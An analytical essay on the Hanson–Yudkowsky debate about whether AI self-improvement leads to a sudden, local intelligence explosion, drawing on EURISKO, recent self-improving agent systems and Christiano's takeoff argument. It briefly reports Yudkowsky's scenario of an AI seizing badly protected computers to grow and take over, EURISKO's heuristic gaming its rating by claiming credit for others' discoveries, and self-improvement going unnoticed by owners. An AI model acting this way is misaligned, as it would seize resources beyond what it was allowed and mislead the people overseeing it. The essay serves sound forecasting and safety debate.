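Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position in a post called "AI Go Foom". On this view, a machine can rewrite all of its code, while people can hardly change their own brains. A machine that concentrates on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter, and eventually overtakes any slower-growing rival. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, a single computer could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days.

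In a reply he described as hurried, Yudkowsky said that an AI that puts its ideas back into its own design makes no progress below a certain threshold and goes "FOOM" above it. He later explained that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the resulting AI would quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that the takeoff would happen in one place.

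The debate combines three questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Does self-improvement accelerate sharply? | Yes, once an AI can improve the algorithms it thinks with | Sharp accelerations happen, but very rarely |
| Can one project pull far ahead? | Yes, because its gains go straight back into the AI | Probably not, because information leaks and rivals copy |
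| What does progress consist of? | Mainly insights into how to think | Many small improvements and a great deal of knowledge |

Acceleration alone doesn't show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right. Hanson extrapolated from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and expected the next great innovation to bring an economy that doubles about every month. But he expected many competitors to share in that growth, as they did in farming and industry. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with both views.

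### EURISKO

The debate included an example of partial self-modification: EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

EURISKO used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to try next. Lenat applied it to several fields, including chip design and Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. In Traveller, the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" might suggest a fleet of very many tiny ships. The program could also apply its heuristics to one another, and it went from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became Traveller champion without having played a person before.

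Lenat put most of his conceptual effort into finding a way to write the heuristics so that they could change one another and usually still work. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics that many of these alterations produced another meaningful idea, but heuristics had no such convenient form until Lenat designed one.

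EURISKO was also an early example of a program gaming its objective. Lenat reported that one of its heuristics earned a high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other valuable discoveries.

After a while, EURISKO's changes to itself stopped leading to further changes. Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics, but he couldn't keep it going. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight, since it made its changes either blindly or by simple rules. Lenat thought it had too little knowledge. Hyperagents, which can also edit the part of itself that makes improvements, has more insight and more knowledge than EURISKO had.

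| | EURISKO | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Its heuristics, including those that change heuristics | Its code and prompts, including the improver |
| Where its ideas come from | Simple rules and nearly random variation | A language model that reads the code and earlier results |
| What it knows at the start | What Lenat wrote in | What the base model learned from human text |
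| What filters its changes | Partly Lenat, by hand | Automatic scoring |
| Outcome | Stalled | Levels off within a few hundred rounds |

A hyperagent can change a much smaller share of its ability than EURISKO could, because most of that ability comes from frozen weights, while EURISKO relied mostly on heuristics it could rewrite. The two systems may have levelled off for different reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that insight and knowledge make no difference. Yudkowsky was concerned with a highly capable system that could rewrite most of what made it capable, and neither system fits that description.

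### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Hanson tested the idea against the history of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

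Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected 20% gain from better text editing would really be 2%, because most of the work happens in the brain and a text editor can't change that. Yudkowsky made a similar calculation for an optimizing compiler that works on its own code. If it gains 20% in speed and each gain allows another one a fifth as large (r = 0.2 in the earlier notation), the gains are 20, 4, 0.8 points and so on, and the total never exceeds 25%.

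Today's scaffold edits resemble Engelbart's tools in that they help with the work around a base model that does most of the reasoning. But Hyperagents went further by evolving improvers that also worked better in a field where they hadn't evolved, so its loop did produce something better at making improvements. Nobody has shown that such gains grow from round to round, which an intelligence explosion would require.

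Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that he would expect these systems to stall, because a system with frozen weights can't rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. His theory predicts an intelligence explosion above a threshold, so the absence of one below it doesn't refute the theory. But if every system that stalls is counted as below the threshold, those systems can't be evidence for the theory either, and testing it requires an independent way to determine where the threshold is.

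In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might cross it through, for example, a sudden gain in computing power. He imagines an AI on 1,000 processors that would need 50 years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly protected computers. Even if this makes the AI only 10 times as fast at improving itself, the 50 years become 5, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware. This route looks less likely than it did in 2008, because AI companies already use so much computing power that a further 10,000-fold increase would be hard to find.

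He also expected a jump once an AI understands AI research as well as human researchers do. Such an AI would have to be able to rewrite both a standard AI textbook and its own code. This marker is much more useful because people can check whether an AI has reached it.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment close to that. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind machine-learning papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' human authors graded the work. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had obviously failed.

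Salvaggio thinks much recent progress comes from training on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and he doubts that this will teach a model to choose good research questions. He also worries that many copies of one model will converge on the same ideas. But the same article quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who said in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away". The experiment used models from the summer or earlier, so it can't rule out Patel's forecast, but it suggests that those models had not reached Yudkowsky's marker.

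A reader of *Hard Takeoff*, luzr, raised an objection that applies well to today's systems. luzr wrote that an AI's program code would probably be small and already well optimized, and that most of its "mind" would be a vast number of learned connections, as in a neural network. Those connections might be as hard for the AI to reorganize as neurons are for people. The AI could still build a better AI, but it might not be able to improve itself.

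Another reader replied that for an AI, building a new AI and improving itself are practically the same thing. That is mostly right for the question of an explosion. A company whose models help train their successors could in principle get the feedback that Yudkowsky described without any model editing its own weights. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include this, even when people still do almost all the work. But each such round takes months, and an explosion within weeks would need much faster rounds or a very large gain from a single one.

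### Whether one project can keep its gains

Hanson listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead of its rivals. The table applies five of them to scaffolds and base models.

| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead | Scaffolds | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller | Researchers publish many of them, and anyone can read the code | Leading companies keep many weights and methods secret |
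| Shared standards | Smaller | One scaffold can often run several models | Developers rarely combine parts of different models |
| Unequal resources | Larger | A long search costs thousands of dollars | Few companies can afford the largest training runs |
| A few crucial design choices | Larger | Most gains come from many small edits | Hard to tell from outside |
| Earlier wins that help with later ones | Larger | Little sign of this so far | Likely, if a company's models help build their successors |

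Scaffold improvements have spread much as Hanson would expect. A different team built the HGM within months of the DGM's release, and the HGM's search is now part of both the MGM and the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Once a useful scaffold is public, a rival can also copy it without repeating the search that found it. One scaffold that the DGM evolved with an Anthropic model also worked with an OpenAI model, though another DGM scaffold improved other models' results very little.

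Base models support Yudkowsky's side better. He argued in 2008 that AI projects with different values would have less reason to share with one another than Engelbart had to share the mouse with fellow scientists. He also thought that an AI's gains in intelligence couldn't spread to people, because people can't install them in their own brains. Anthropic has since used its newest models internally before releasing them, and it redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers.

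A later LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges whose predictions were better using only the collected debate, a document chosen in advance to avoid picking out especially good or bad predictions. One commenter sides with Yudkowsky on reuse, because developers mostly train each new AI system without reusing parts of earlier ones, which would be surprising on Hanson's view. Another comment says that averaging the weights of two models seems to work only for diffusion models, a type of image generator. So although a rival can copy a scaffold's file-search tool, it can't easily move one skill from a competitor's model into its own.

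The faster the leader is improving, the more a secret helps it. Suppose rivals can copy everything the leader does after six months. If the leader's ability grows by 5% a month, it stays about a third ahead (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). If its ability doubles every month, as Hanson thought the economy might, the same delay makes it 64 times as capable as its rivals (2⁶ = 64). At that speed, Hanson's argument works only if copying speeds up too, which it might, since rivals could use AI to do the copying.

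The evidence so far is closer to the first case. Several companies have strong base models, and a company that doubles its pace over a year can still be caught. But this could change even if companies keep their secrets only as well as they do now.

### A few insights or a great deal of content

Lenat responded to EURISKO's failure by starting Cyc in 1984. The project's staff wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, in a formal language, so that it would eventually have enough to learn the rest by reading and asking questions. Yudkowsky considered this a waste of Lenat's life and wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible. He argued that if knowledge matters more than architecture, an AI has less to gain from redesigning its architecture, which makes an explosion that starts from such a redesign less likely.

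Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and had high hopes for the next ten years. The breakthrough came instead from neural networks trained on huge amounts of ordinary text. Hanson had wrongly expected AI to be able to use Cyc's database well before it could use random human writing.

Hanson was less wrong about the importance of content in general. A fairly general learning method beat hand-coded knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but it needed an enormous amount of human writing to work. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sided with Hanson on whether human content matters.

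Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to this question in 2017, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed versions that had used human games. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, because a simple system had played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He thought human-level AI would probably need many more such tools after AlphaGo Zero.

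Language models partly support both sides of the debate. Their basic training relies on human content, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, but Absolute Zero later improved a language model using exercises the model wrote for itself. A code interpreter checked the answers, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. Both results provide little evidence about fields without an equally reliable check.

The gains from self-modification have mostly come in small pieces, which also supports Hanson's view. The best DGM agent differed from the first by six ordinary edits, and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. RSIFlow is a partial exception, since a single update produced most of the increase in its improver's gain.

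But Hanson went on to argue that if tools need thousands of small insights, they need a large community to supply them, so no small team could get far ahead. AI weakens the link between needing many insights and needing a large community. The DGM tried 80 edits in two weeks without a community of toolmakers, and Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at once. If AI can find the small improvements, one company might be able to do work that once took an industry, and progress could be local even if it is as piecemeal as Hanson expected.

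### Christiano's argument from slightly worse AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, without settling the matter, and Hanson remained sceptical. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more later. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he still thought a local explosion was unlikely, because an AI would have to find an unusually powerful way to improve itself, one that kept working for a long time and across many tasks, without its owners noticing the danger.

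Hanson had expected human-level AI to start with copies of human brains running on computers. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his position became less relevant as machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual progress with a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds".

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. Many competing developers will have strong reason to use that version as soon as it is useful, so the better one will arrive in a world that AI has already sped up and will have less of a lead over everything else. Christiano calls a takeoff gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though even that growth would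 be far faster than any in history.

*Hard Takeoff* contains a possible counterexample in human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of human size, and their anatomy isn't radically different from a chimpanzee brain's, yet only humans developed science and industry. Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence that a few final changes can make a mind far more powerful. Christiano replies that natural selection hadn't favoured apes for their ability to develop technology, so small changes could still produce a large gain in that ability. AI developers deliberately look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

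The record of self-improving systems so far fits Christiano's account fairly well. In STOP, weaker models made the improver worse, while GPT-4 made it better. GPT-4 had crossed a threshold of a kind, but no explosion followed. Later systems made modest gains in the improver, and AI became a useful assistant to researchers well before it could replace them.

People's continuing role can also explain how progress might speed up gradually. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* named Phil pointed out that people would do much of the work at first, which ties the AI to human speed. He also objected that if nobody can predict the course of self-improvement, nobody can rule out a moderate pace. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers who cannot predict an asteroid's exact path can still estimate how small a gap it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. He thought a pace familiar to humans was a similarly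 small target.

The earlier calculation for Claude's 26% assumed that AI does its share of the work instantly. For larger shares, it gives the following speeds.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI takes over the work step by step, progress passes through all the moderate speeds without needing exactly the right law of diminishing returns. But the last steps increase the speed most. Going from 50% to 80% of the work multiplies it by 2.5, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 10. A smooth rise in AI's abilities could therefore still end in a very sharp acceleration, which is the best answer available to Yudkowsky. He made a similar comparison with a pile of uranium, which can become a self-sustaining reactor when someone adds a little more. The calculation leaves out the time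 experiments take, which could keep the speed well below these figures even if AI did all the thinking.

### Observations that would favour each side

Some of these disagreements depend on things that people can measure before any explosion occurs.

| Measurement | Result that favours Yudkowsky | Result that favours Hanson or Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Swap tests of successive base models as improvers | Each new model beats the last by a larger margin | The margins stay level or shrink |
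| The gap between a leading company's best internal model and its rivals' | It widens as AI does more of the research | Rivals keep catching up within months |
| The source of large gains | One discovery makes a successor far more capable at the same computing cost | Many small changes add up, and most of them spread |
| Growth of the world economy | Little change until one project leaps ahead | A doubling in four years comes before a doubling in one |

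Larger margins in the swap tests would support Yudkowsky only on acceleration. Hanson could still be right that the gains spread to other companies, so measuring the gap between companies matters more for their main disagreement.

The clearest test would come if AI matched the best human researchers at AI research, which Patel expects soon. *Hard Takeoff* predicts a jump at around that point. If progress after that point continued for several years at only two or three times its earlier pace, Yudkowsky could no longer easily say that the systems were below the threshold. If one company's models instead made decades of progress in a few weeks while its rivals fell far behind, Hanson would have been wrong about the question he cared about most. Outsiders might not see either result in time, because the relevant models might be unreleased.
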